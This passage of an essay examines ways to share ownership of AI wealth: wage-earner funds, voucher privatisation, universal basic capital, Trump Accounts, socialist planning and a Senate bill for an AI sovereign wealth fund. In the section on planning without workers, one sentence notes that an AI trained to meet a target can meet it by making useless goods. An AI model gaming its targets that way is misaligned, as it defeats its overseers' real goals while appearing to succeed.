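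The leadership's refusal seems to have been decisive, and the lack of any personal benefit left voters with little reason to overrule it.

### Funds for people without jobs

LO's main justification would not apply in a post-labour economy. Swedish workers could say they had paid for the shares by accepting lower wages, but people who earn no wages have made no such sacrifice. Their claim would have to rest on society's contribution to AI or on the rent it earns. Union control would also fail, because a fully automated company has no local union to cast its votes. Korpi's citizens' funds would work much better.

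The dividends would also have to go to people rather than to training and culture. This wouldn't slow the transfer of ownership, because the funds get their shares from new issues, not reinvested dividends. But the payments would be small for a long time. After ten years at a 10% return, the funds would hold 18% of each company. If profits made up 30% of national income and companies paid out half of them, the funds would receive about 2.7% of national income.

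A levy of this kind therefore has to begin decades before people need the money. The wait shortens if automation makes companies more profitable, since doubling the return roughly halves the time needed. The one-off 50% levy in the 2026 Senate bill would remove the wait, but owners would lose much more at once.

Sweden's experience also bears on countries that import their AI. Meidner's plan covered only profits made in Sweden, and multinationals could have shifted some of those abroad. The LO researcher Lennart Nyström saw a deeper problem in 1977. If the funds took over IBM's operations in Järfälla, near Stockholm, they would still have to make products that fitted IBM's computer systems. Similarly, a country that took over a foreign AI company's local data centres would have the buildings and chips but still depend on that company for the models.

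## Giving every citizen shares: Russia's vouchers and universal basic capital

Sweden's wage-earner funds held their shares collectively, so no worker owned any to keep or sell. A government can instead give each citizen shares of their own. Several formerly communist countries did this in the 1990s, when the state owned nearly every company and few people had the savings to buy one. Russia's programme reached almost the whole population within months, yet a few years later a small group controlled the country's most valuable companies.

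### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles from a savings bank for 25 roubles. About 98% of the population did. The holder could exchange it for shares in a company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the programme, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars. For most of the next two years, vouchers traded for between $5 and $20.

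Vouchers bought only a minority of the shares. The government needed the cooperation of managers and workers, so it let them choose the terms for buying shares in their own company. About three quarters of companies chose an option that sold employees and managers 51% of the votes at 1.7 times the July 1992 book value. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, so the shares soon cost them very little in real terms. The state then auctioned an average of about a fifth of each company for vouchers. Some 15,000 medium and large companies had gone through the process by the time the vouchers expired in mid-1994.

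The economist Andrei Shleifer, who advised the Russian government, calculated with Maxim Boycko and Robert Vishny that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry, including oil and gas, at less than $12 billion, about the value of the American cereal maker Kellogg. Buyers doubted that shareholders would ever see a profit. It was understandable for a family to sell its vouchers for several days' pay each, but it gave up a great deal by doing so. At auction prices, the oil company Lukoil was worth roughly $700 million. By August 1997 its stock market value was about $16 billion, though Russian shares crashed the next year.

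Joseph Blasi, the Rutgers scholar who now proposes an AI permanent fund, surveyed Russian companies with two colleagues in the mid-1990s. Employees, including managers, still owned a little under 60% of the average company in 1996, and ordinary workers held most of that. But workers had little control. Managers kept the share register and could refuse to record a sale to an outsider. They also pressed workers to hand over their votes, and bought workers' shares cheaply when wages were months late.

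Controlling a company was also worth more than owning shares in it. Suppose oil costs $5 a barrel to pump and sells abroad for $15. A manager with 10% of the company receives $1 of the $10 profit. If the company instead sells its oil for $6 to a trading firm that the manager owns, the trading firm makes $9 and the manager receives $9.10 in total. The workers still hold their shares, but the company's profit has fallen to $1 a barrel.

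### Loans for shares

In late 1995 the government, short of cash, borrowed about $800 million from a few banks and other businesses, with its stakes in twelve large companies as security. The banks ran the auctions in which they were bidding, and shut out rivals. When the government failed to repay, the lenders sold the stakes, mostly to firms they controlled. One bank lent $170 million against 38% of Norilsk Nickel, the giant metals producer. Another, Menatep, ended up with about 78% of the oil company Yukos for roughly $310 million. Within two years Yukos had a stock market value of several billion dollars.

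The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky later found that 22 business groups controlled about 40% of sales in the industries they studied. Scholars disagree about how much of this the vouchers caused. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, who had worked on Russia's company law, argued in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that Russia privatised too fast, handing companies to insiders before it had laws or courts that could stop theft, and that the thieves used the proceeds to buy more companies. Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman replied in *A Normal Country* that such concentration is common in middle-income countries. Treisman has also argued that people exaggerate the effect of loans for shares, which covered few companies and in several cases left the existing managers in charge.

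The vouchers probably did little to create the concentration directly, since they were used to buy only about a fifth of the shares, but they also did little to prevent it. People who sold their vouchers helped buyers assemble large blocks of shares, and people who kept a few shares owned too little to have much reason to monitor the managers. A country that gave out AI shares in the same way could expect a similar result unless its courts were much better than Russia's.

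### How Czech funds gathered the vouchers

Czechoslovakia, and after 1993 the Czech Republic, put a much larger part of its industry into a voucher scheme. An adult paid 1,035 crowns, about a quarter of the average monthly wage, for a booklet of 1,000 points with which to bid for shares. Few people signed up until Viktor Kožený, a young financier, advertised that his Harvard funds would pay anyone who entrusted their points to them ten times the fee after a year and a day. Rival funds made similar promises, and about 8.5 million people took part in the first round. They gave 72% of their points to investment funds. About a dozen fund groups controlled some 40% of all points, and state-controlled banks had set up many of the largest.

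The funds solved one Russian problem, because a fund with 20% of a company had enough at stake to justify monitoring its managers. But hardly anyone monitored the funds. The manager of a fund with assets of 1 billion crowns, allowed to charge up to 2%, could earn 20 million a year in fees. The same manager could gain 80 million, four times the maximum annual fee, by selling a holding worth 100 million to their own private company for 20 million. Hundreds of thousands of small investors would bear the loss. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and economists adopted the word. A Prague court eventually sentenced Kožený, who had left the country, to ten years in prison for fraud.

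In *Ownership and the Temptation to Loot*, Robert Cull, Jana Matesova and Mary Shirley found that Czech companies privatised through vouchers did worse than comparable companies with other kinds of owner. Even so, Czech incomes remained among the most equal in Europe, so vouchers do not always lead to an outcome like Russia's. One likely reason is that the country had no oil fields to fight over and most people still lived on wages. Neither would help in a post-labour economy, where people would have no wages and a few companies might hold much of the wealth.

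### Shares that money cannot buy

The American economist John Roemer proposed a remedy in *A Future for Socialism* (1994). The state would give each citizen an equal number of coupons at adulthood, and citizens would use them to buy shares, mainly through mutual funds. They could exchange their shares for others and would receive dividends in cash, but nobody could buy shares or coupons with money. When a person died, their holdings would return to the state.

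Suppose every household receives shares that pay $200 a year and would sell for $4,000 on an ordinary market. One poor household owes $4,000 on credit cards at 25% interest. Twenty years later, automation has raised dividends twentyfold.

| | Shares the household can sell | Roemer's coupon shares |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Sells for $4,000 and clears the debt | Cannot sell, still owes $4,000 |
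| Interest saved | $1,000 a year | None |
| Dividends in the early years | None | $200 a year |
| Dividends after 20 years | None | $4,000 a year |
| At death | Nothing left to inherit | Shares return to the state |

The household is right to sell in the first year, because it saves $1,000 of interest by giving up $200 of dividends. Shares therefore move from people with debts to people with spare money even if nobody cheats and the price is fair. Roemer's rule stops this but leaves the household worse off for years, so such a scheme would also need to provide cash help.

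Roemer also had a political reason for the rule. Someone who owns a large part of industry gains from lax pollution laws, or from a war that raises profits, and can spend heavily to get them, while someone with an average holding gains only a few dollars and breathes the same dirty air. If nobody could accumulate shares, fewer people would have a reason to lobby for such policies. Fewer might also have a reason to lobby against AI safety rules.

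The rule would not stop a household from signing a private contract to pass its dividends to a lender, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such contracts. Nor would it stop a Czech-style fund manager from looting a fund, which is partly why Roemer wanted banks to supervise companies. Companies could not raise cash by selling shares to savers, so they would borrow from banks, or issue shares for coupons and exchange the coupons for money at the state treasury. AI companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on construction, so whoever set that exchange rate would have great influence over how much AI a country built.

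### Trump Accounts

The United States has since begun to give shares to children, though on a small scale. A 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which opened on 4 July 2026 for citizens under 18. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born between 2025 and 2028. According to the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026), families had requested more than six million accounts by the launch, and over 86% of the requests came from families earning less than $200,000. About the same proportion of all American households earn less than that, so the figure is not evidence that the scheme is progressive.

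Supporters prefer the accounts to a welfare programme. Senator Ted Cruz praised them for "making every child and every American a capitalist", and Vice President JD Vance also prefers giving people assets to giving them cash. Advocates of universal basic capital often share this preference. Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* calls the approach "pre-distribution", which means spreading ownership before the income arrives instead of taxing the income of a few owners afterwards.

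Families and employers may add a combined $5,000 a year, according to the IRS, the American tax agency. Gifts from the government or a charity to a whole group of children do not count towards this limit. If the accounts return 5% a year after inflation, a child who receives only the $1,000 would have about $2,400 at 18, which would pay $72 a year at a 3% payout. A child whose parents add $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, which would pay roughly $4,300. The accounts give everyone a little capital, but they also give richer parents a new way to save for their children.

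The money must be invested in low-cost funds that track an index of mostly American companies until the end of the year in which the child turns 17. After that, the investment limits end and the account works much like an ordinary retirement account. Its owner can take money out early, though often with a tax penalty. None of Roemer's protections apply, so a 19-year-old with debts faces the same choice as the household in the table.

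### Putting AI shares in children's accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours filling the accounts with shares in AI companies, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2026). The accounts cannot hold an AI index fund, because the law rules out any index limited to one industry, as the Treasury and IRS explain in a proposed regulation from August 2026. But the accounts can hold an S&P 500 fund, which is already heavily invested in AI companies.

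Donors can now give individual shares instead. Shortly before the launch, the Treasury Department announced that the government would accept large gifts of listed stock (*Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts*). Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, promised one share each to more than two million children (Hoffman 2026, *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). In October Elon Musk promised a share to every American under 18 in 2027, a gift worth about $10.7 billion, or $148 per child.

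Tax rules favour gifts of shares over cash. A founder who sells shares to donate the money pays tax on the gain, whereas one who donates the shares directly pays none and can deduct their full market value, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost. Brady (2026), in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, lists drawbacks for the children: a September 2026 rule makes them hold donated stock for at least five years, one company is riskier than an index, and parents cannot refuse a company they object to. SpaceX shares fell by about 10% between Shotwell's announcement in July and Musk's in October. Donors can also choose which children benefit, and Shotwell planned to favour those near SpaceX's sites in Texas, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests.

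The payouts are small next to lost wages. Giving every American child $10,000 of AI shares would cost about $720 billion, roughly two thirds of Anthropic's value at its offer price in November. At a 3% payout, each child would receive $300 a year.

Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $55 billion at the offer price, or $160 per American. Brady points out that the fund is a company and not a charity, so Anthropic's leaders can decide how to spend the money. In October Anthropic would not say whether Americans would receive any of the shares directly (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*). Separately, an Anthropic founder may make a large gift to Trump accounts, which Bessent expected within weeks (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says*).

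Belinfanti's *Citizen Capitalism* proposes a single Universal Fund that would collect donated shares from companies and individuals and pay dividends to every citizen who joined, at no cost to them. The fund would spread risk and treat a child in Ohio the same as one in Texas, whatever each donor preferred, but it would still depend on owners choosing to give.

### Anthropic's capital accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that universal capital accounts could help support people if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He mentioned them in one sentence, alongside a universal basic income. Anthropic (2026), an economic policy framework published at the same time, would make the existing accounts permanent and extend them first to young adults and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and later to all working-age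 adults. People could withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and the accounts could receive shares in AI companies.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduced the framework, says the existing accounts cannot hold a stake in AI companies. This is only partly true, because the accounts can invest in the S&P 500, which includes some AI companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the proposal, since a government programme that bought AI shares would support their price. The framework leaves open who would pay for the shares.

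Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow slowly and would not help people who lose their jobs soon. It wants to start them while unemployment is still around 5%, to give them time to grow, and would rely on unemployment insurance and other income support in the meantime. The withdrawals are harder to reconcile with that plan, because a worker who spends the account on retraining no longer has it when AI takes over the next job too. The people who most need capital income later would therefore be the most likely to have used up their capital.

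### Supershares

M. B. Garman, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, proposes that large companies transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone (summarised in Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*). To discourage companies from moving abroad, Garman suggests basing the contribution on sales inside the country.

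Suppose the levy is 10% of a company's value, multiplied by the fraction of its sales made in the country. An AI company worth $500 billion that makes 4% of its sales in Spain would owe Spain shares worth $2 billion, wherever it has its headquarters. Moving abroad would not reduce what it owed unless it also gave up its Spanish customers. This levy would appeal to countries that import their AI, because an ordinary share levy reaches only domestic companies. But Spain would have to be willing to shut out a company that refused, and a small country might lose more from that than the company would.

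### UBC compared with UBI

Growiec and colleagues also compare universal basic capital with universal basic income in a model where AI can eventually do all essential work. In the model, production needs physical capital, such as robots and computers, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Software is easy to copy, so once it can do all the thinking it becomes abundant, and hardware limits growth. Hardware's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares going to wages and AI software approach zero.

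How far a UBI reduces inequality depends on how the government pays for it. With a tax on capital income at rate $\tau$, each of $N$ households receives

$$y_i = Y\left[(1-\tau)k_i + \frac{\tau}{N}\right]$$

where $Y$ is output and $k_i$ is the household's fraction of all capital. A UBC scheme that spreads a fraction $\tau$ of all capital equally gives exactly the same incomes. The difference appears when the economy grows. Take ten households that produce 100 with machines alone, one of which owns 70% of the capital while the others split the rest.

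| | Large owner | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Output 100, no policy | 70 | 3.33 |
| Output 100, half of capital or its income shared | 40 | 6.67 |
| Output 200, half of capital shared (UBC) | 80 | 13.33 |
| Output 200, UBI still fixed at 5 per household | 110 | 10 |

UBC grows automatically with the capital stock, but a UBI grows only if the law requires it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against such a law, and suspect that a capital tax would also be easier to dodge. They describe this comparison of incentives as speculative. Their model makes no numerical forecasts, and it assumes that AI does what people want and that the state can somehow acquire the shares.

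Two of its results matter for the American proposals. First, if nearly all income goes to hardware in the long run, shares in companies that own chips, data centres and robots will pay far more than shares in companies that mainly make models, so filling children's accounts with shares in model makers could be a poor investment. Second, UBC reduces inequality only if people can neither transfer their holdings nor accumulate other people's. Trump Accounts do not meet this condition once their owners become adults.

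Shares that nobody can sell or bequeath are very close to a public fund that pays everyone the same dividend. Holding them individually mainly gives citizens the right to choose among funds and to vote, which is why Trammell and Ho rank UBC above a sovereign wealth fund for the control it gives people. The Czech experience suggests, however, that most people would hand that right to a fund manager.

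## State planning and the economic calculation debate

Public funds and citizens' shares change who receives a company's profits, but companies still buy and sell at market prices. Under state planning, another form of common ownership, the state owns all the means of production, and a planning office decides what to make and how. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any office could do this well. AI has revived the argument because a computer might succeed where human planners failed.

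### Mises on prices

Suppose planners want a railway across some hills. A tunnel takes 1,000 tonnes of steel and 90,000 hours of work. A longer route around the hills takes 3,000 tonnes and 50,000 hours. The longer route is cheaper only if a tonne of steel is worth less than 20 hours of work. In a market economy, a railway company can decide using the price of steel, which reflects what other buyers would pay to use the steel for something else.

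The Austrian economist Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that socialist planners could not answer such questions. If the state owns all the steel, nobody trades it, so it has no price. Mises accepted that people could still buy consumer goods with money, and that a farmer working alone could weigh hunting against grazing without prices. But a modern product passes through too many stages for one mind to follow, so planners would be "groping in the dark". He also rejected hours of work as a substitute for prices, because they leave out the natural resources used up and treat all kinds of work alike.

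### Lange's planning board

The Polish economist Lange (1936) replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* that planners could set prices themselves. In his scheme, a planning board announces a price for every input. Factory managers must take the prices as given, choose the cheapest way to produce, and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel if it runs short and lowers it if it piles up. After enough rounds, supply matches demand without private ownership or trading of steel mills.

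The state also receives the profits. According to WordDisk's *Lange model*, the board reinvests them to reach a target rate of growth and pays the population a social dividend. For Lange this was a supplement to wages, but in a post-labour economy it would be nearly everyone's main income. If output is 100, wages are 5 and the board invests 40, the dividend is 55. Politicians would decide how to split the 95 between investment and dividends, and this would be the country's most important economic decision.

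Many economists after the Second World War thought Lange had won the debate. Don Lavoie argued in 1985 that the two sides had talked past each other, since Lange showed how to find the right prices in an unchanging economy, whereas Mises was concerned with one that keeps changing. While the planning board is searching for the right prices, factories may order more steel than exists. In a market the steel goes to the highest bidder, but Lange gave no clear rule for who goes without. Mises added that managers who follow rules cannot replace investors who move their own money out of failing firms. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, answer that experts can judge investments well for the sake of their reputations, and remark that Mises and Hayek defended capitalism without needing the prospect of great wealth.

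### Hayek on knowledge

Hayek (1945) made a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The economic problem would be pure calculation if somebody already had all the relevant information, but nobody does. One example is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty cargo ships. The shipper knows which ship has room this week, but that knowledge never reaches a statistical office and is useless a month later.

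Prices let people act on local knowledge without sharing it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. Lange returned to the debate in 1967, when computers could solve the planners' equations directly, and called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". This is a good reply to the objection that there are too many equations to solve, but it does not answer Hayek's objection that planners would lack the data to put in them.

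### How Soviet factories hid capacity

Soviet planners drew up a balance sheet for each major product, with its sources on one side and its uses on the other. Changing one sheet unbalanced others, because more cars need more steel, and more steel needs more coal and electricity. The economist Alec Nove estimated that there were 10 to 12 million distinct Soviet products, but the country's first input-output table, in 1960, covered only 157. Planners therefore lumped many products together in their orders to factories, and the factories bartered with each other to get what they lacked.

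Factory managers also had good reason to mislead the planners. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year and its target is 100. If it makes 120, next year's target will be 120 and the manager may miss it, so a sensible manager makes 102, collects the bonus and hides the spare capacity. The economist Joseph Berliner heard many such accounts from émigré Soviet managers he interviewed for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Quantity targets also hurt quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*, a novel about Soviet planners, notes that a manager judged on quantity does better with ten million defective products than with 9,999,999 working ones. But the review treats misallocation between factories as the bigger problem.

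This system industrialised a poor country quickly, and by Western estimates the economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1950s. Growth had slowed to around 2% by the early 1980s. Planning seems to have worked best when the state knew what it wanted, such as steel and power stations, and could copy the technology.

### Chile's Cybersyn

In 1971, Chile's socialist government under Salvador Allende, which was nationalising much of the country's industry, hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a less centralised system called Cybersyn. Factories reported a few daily figures, such as output and absences, by telex to a computer in Santiago, whose software checked for unusual changes. A factory had a fixed time to solve a problem before the system alerted the level above. Beer intended this to protect the factories' independence.

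Eden Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) reports that by May 1973 Cybersyn at least partly covered about 27% of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue. The telex network was the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to find shortages and direct the few trucks still working. Engineers did most of the modelling, although Beer had wanted workers to do it, and a futuristic control room never went into regular use. A military coup ended the project in September 1973. Cybersyn shows that a poor country could collect useful data quickly with 1970s equipment, but it did not run long enough to show whether it could plan an economy.

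### Calculating a balanced plan

Cottrell, an economist, and Cockshott, a computer scientist, argue that computers have removed the main obstacle to planning. In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), they add that the Soviet collapse discredited one form of planning, which had its own faults, rather than planning in general.

Take an economy with two products. Each unit of electricity uses up 0.2 units of steel, and each unit of steel uses up 0.5 units of electricity. People want 80 units of electricity and 20 of steel for their own use. Total output $x$ must cover both these final uses $f$ and whatever production itself uses up:

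$$x = Ax + f \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = (I-A)^{-1}f$$

The table $A$ holds the input requirements, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A computer can find the answer by repeatedly adding the inputs that the last round's output would require:

| Round | Electricity | Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Final uses only | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 90 | 36 |
| 2 | 98 | 38 |
| 3 | 99 | 39.6 |
| Exact answer | 100 | 40 |

With 10 million products, solving the equations by the standard method would have taken a 1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years. Repeated rounds of approximation would have taken about three years. But most products need only a hundred or so direct inputs, so nearly all the entries in $A$ are zeros. A program that skips them would have finished in 17 minutes. Today's fastest supercomputers are several billion times faster and could finish even the standard method in about three hours.

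The same table gives the total labour in each product. If a unit of electricity takes 1 hour of direct work and a unit of steel takes 4, then electricity contains 2 hours and steel 5 once the work in their inputs is counted. Cottrell and Cockshott would use these totals as the measure of cost. Workers would receive certificates for hours worked, which they could exchange for consumer goods but not pass on or invest. If a coat that contains 10 hours of labour sold for 12 hours' worth of certificates, the planners would increase coat production.

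### Shalizi's objections

Many plans balance, so a balanced plan is not necessarily a good one. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Shalizi (2012) considers the harder task of finding the best one. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had created a tool for this task in 1939. His method, linear programming, maximises a weighted sum of outputs within the available resources.

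The computing time for such a problem grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$, where $n$ is the number of quantities to choose. Shalizi generously assumes that a desktop computer could handle 12 million products in a second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan must treat the same product in different places as different products. With 1,000 places, there are 1,000 times as many quantities to choose, and computing one plan takes about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

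Faster computers have weakened this objection. The largest machines now do around ten million times as many operations per second as a 2012 desktop, which would cut a thousand years of computation to about an hour if the work divided perfectly among their chips. But Shalizi called the figure of 1,000 places very conservative, and the plan must also distinguish between goods delivered on different dates. If the problem grew a millionfold, the same machine would need around three million years. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a balancing method whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of products, but the method does not guarantee the best plan.

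Real production also has fixed costs. A chip factory costs billions before it makes a single chip, and half a factory makes none. Linear programming cannot represent this, and no known general method solves problems with fixed costs quickly. Markets also handle fixed costs badly, since fixed costs lead to monopolies.

Shalizi's other objections concern people. Factory managers could lie about what their factories can produce, and the mathematics cannot prevent this. Somebody must also choose the weights for every product, such as how many towels are worth one nappy. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but the officials who filled in the details would also make value judgements. People often dislike what they thought they wanted, so any plan needs feedback from sales. Shalizi also criticises markets, because they give more weight to a rich person's whim than to a poor person's hunger.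 He thinks planning works inside a company because profit gives the company a single, narrow goal, which an entire economy lacks.

### A new algorithm for linear programming

Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released papers in which AI had solved several famous optimisation problems. One result was a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in earlier polynomial-time algorithms, the number of arithmetic steps can grow with the number of digits in the data. The limit on the new algorithm's steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

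This matters very little to planners, though it matters a great deal to mathematicians. The difficulty for planners was the number of products, not the length of the numbers, since factory managers rarely know their capacity to more than three or four digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm may still slow down steeply as the number of products grows. It also doesn't help with lying managers, fixed costs or the choice of weights.

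### Planning without workers

Soviet managers often understated their factories' capacity to get easier targets and earn bonuses. Automation would remove this problem, because robots do not need bonuses and a factory run by software could report its true capacity every second. Much of the know-how that Hayek thought people could not write down would be in the machines' records. Planners would still have to set goals carefully, since an AI system trained to meet a target can learn to meet it by making useless goods.

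But automation would also make Cottrell and Cockshott's measure of cost useless. If no product takes any direct work, the labour content of everything is zero, and by their measure steel costs the same as paper. The planners could count electricity instead, but that invites Mises's objection to labour hours, because copper and land would look free. The better choice is a "shadow price" for each scarce input, meaning how much more the economy could achieve with one more unit of it. Kantorovich's method produces these prices, but as far as anyone knows, computing them is as hard as computing the best plan. In an economy without workers, planners would therefore have to solve Shalizi's problem or use markets.

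Some socialists hope that abundance will make most of this unnecessary. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argues that solar power, robots, gene editing and asteroid mining will make necessities so cheap that the state can provide housing, transport, education and health care free. He relies less on a central plan than on local governments, worker-owned firms and public banks. Lange had suggested in 1938 that a rich society could give away goods that people would use little more of if they were free. This suits water or bread better than homes in central London or computing power, where demand is far from satisfied. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the historian Aaron Benanav objects that slow economic growth caused the shortage of good jobs that writers like Bastani blame on automation.

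Benanav has since proposed a planned economy of his own in *Beyond Capitalism*, two essays in New Left Review (2025). Firms would answer for several goals at once, such as efficiency, good working conditions and the environment, and democratic bodies would decide how to weigh these goals when investing. Mises had conceded in 1920 that money cannot measure the beauty of a waterfall that a power station would spoil, but thought people could weigh it against the cost. Under Benanav's plan, many more decisions would be made that way, and each would take argument and time. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects in *Socialism After AI* (2025) that people cannot settle their goals in advance, because they find out what they want from a technology such as AI by using it. His objection is close to Shalizi's point about feedback, and is probably the strongest reason to keep some kind of market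 for consumers even if the state owns every factory. Detailed answers are scarce even among supporters of planning. In the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, the reviewer Flores wrote that a later book by Cockshott and others left more questions than answers.

Someone also has to pay for experiments. Cottrell and Cockshott propose an "innovation budget", split between two or more agencies so that an inventor rejected by one can try another. AI would make many experiments cheaper, but a new kind of chip factory would still need a large sum from a backer willing to risk losing it. A market has thousands of possible backers, though most ignore any given idea, whereas agencies that answer to the same government might well make the same mistake.

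Full automation would make the concentration of power in a planned economy more dangerous. Leon Trotsky, who had helped to build the Soviet state, wrote in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that where the state is the only employer, opposing it means slow starvation. In a fully automated planned economy, the state would be the only source of income and would not need its citizens' work. Soviet managers who hid capacity and workers who slowed down made the plans worse, but they also limited what the planners could do, and automation would remove that limit. Norway divides control of its sovereign wealth fund, and the fund holds only small stakes, so a bad government could do limited damage with it. A state that ran every factory would need much stronger divisions of power, and it would have to create them before it took over the machines.

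## The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Unlike state planning, a bill before the US Senate would keep private companies, but it would give the government half of every large AI company, along with half of the votes. Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist senator from Vermont, introduced it on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would take about three months to give the government its half, whereas Meidner's plan would have taken decades to give Swedish unions half of a typical company.

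The Act's design comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose paper *Sharing the Algorithm* proposed a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in shares. They did not want the government to have a controlling stake, and they left the tax rate to politicians.

### Which companies would pay

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million in a year from these businesses:

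| Business | What the bill counts |
|---|---|
| AI data centres | Sites that train or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and have very dense power supply or liquid cooling |
| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, and the computers, network equipment and storage that contain them, if they are for AI data centres or large models |
| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, roughly half the estimated figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 |
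| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to work with some independence in commerce or industry |

The test counts receipts, not profits, so a company that loses money, like OpenAI, would still pay. Banks that merely use AI, power companies and landowners would owe nothing, so the fund would miss any economic rent that went to them. The definition covers any corporation or partnership, without requiring it to be American. Read literally, it includes TSMC in Taiwan, though Congress could hardly force a foreign company to issue shares.

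### Half of the shares

A company with 100 shares could not simply hand over 50 of them. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains, it would have to create 100 new shares for the fund, bringing the total to 200. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would be worth about half as much. In general, giving the fund a fraction $q$ of a company with $N$ shares takes

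$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,N$$

new shares. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%, which means 150 new shares for every 100 old ones.

The fund would receive shares of each class in proportion to the number outstanding. The founders of Google and Meta would lose their voting majorities, because the fund would get as many ten-vote shares as already exist. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that elect most of the directors. The fund would apparently get the same number of these shares, so the fund and the trust would have to agree on the board.

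Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later sold new shares or paid employees in shares, the bill would also require it to give the fund an equal number.

### Splitting companies in 90 days

AI companies with other businesses would have to separate the two within 90 days. The AI company could not own shares in a business outside AI, lend to it, share directors with it or belong to it. Google would have to split its models and AI data centres from its other activities, and Amazon, which has businesses outside AI, could not keep its stake in Anthropic. Read strictly, the rule might also stop pension funds from holding AI shares, which the drafters presumably did not intend. By comparison, the American telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

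Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares separating a company's AI business from the rest to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon disappeared. Companies could also exploit the split. Suppose Google's AI business would be worth $100 billion if it charged Google's search business a fair price for its models. Just before the split, the two could sign a long contract at a very low price, which would shift $40 billion of that value to the search business. The fund's half of the AI business would then be worth $30 billion instead of $50 billion. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had warned that companies would find it easier to shift value this way if they handed over shares in a separate AI entity.

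Moving abroad would be harder. The tax would still apply after a foreign company took over an American AI company if the old shareholders owned more than half of the new group. It would also apply if executives ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. An exception covers groups with substantial business in the new home country. These rules would not affect an AI company that started abroad.

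### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose the commission's seven members, subject to Senate confirmation, taking four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would be reserved for people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy and public safety. No more than four members could come from one party, but a party that held the presidency and both houses could still choose all seven, including the independents or opponents who filled the other three seats.

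The commission's members would serve five years, could hold no AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years afterwards. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve. The protection against removal may be weaker than it looks, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two other independent agencies while lawsuits over the dismissals continued. The Court did suggest, however, that the Federal Reserve was a special case.

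The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even when this hurt shareholders, and nobody could sue them for it. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board. The bill goes further by requiring the commission to take as many seats as its shares allow. In an ordinary board election, the candidates with the most votes win. If the holders of a quarter of the private shares did not vote, the fund would cast 57% of the votes and could fill every seat.

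### What the fund would be worth

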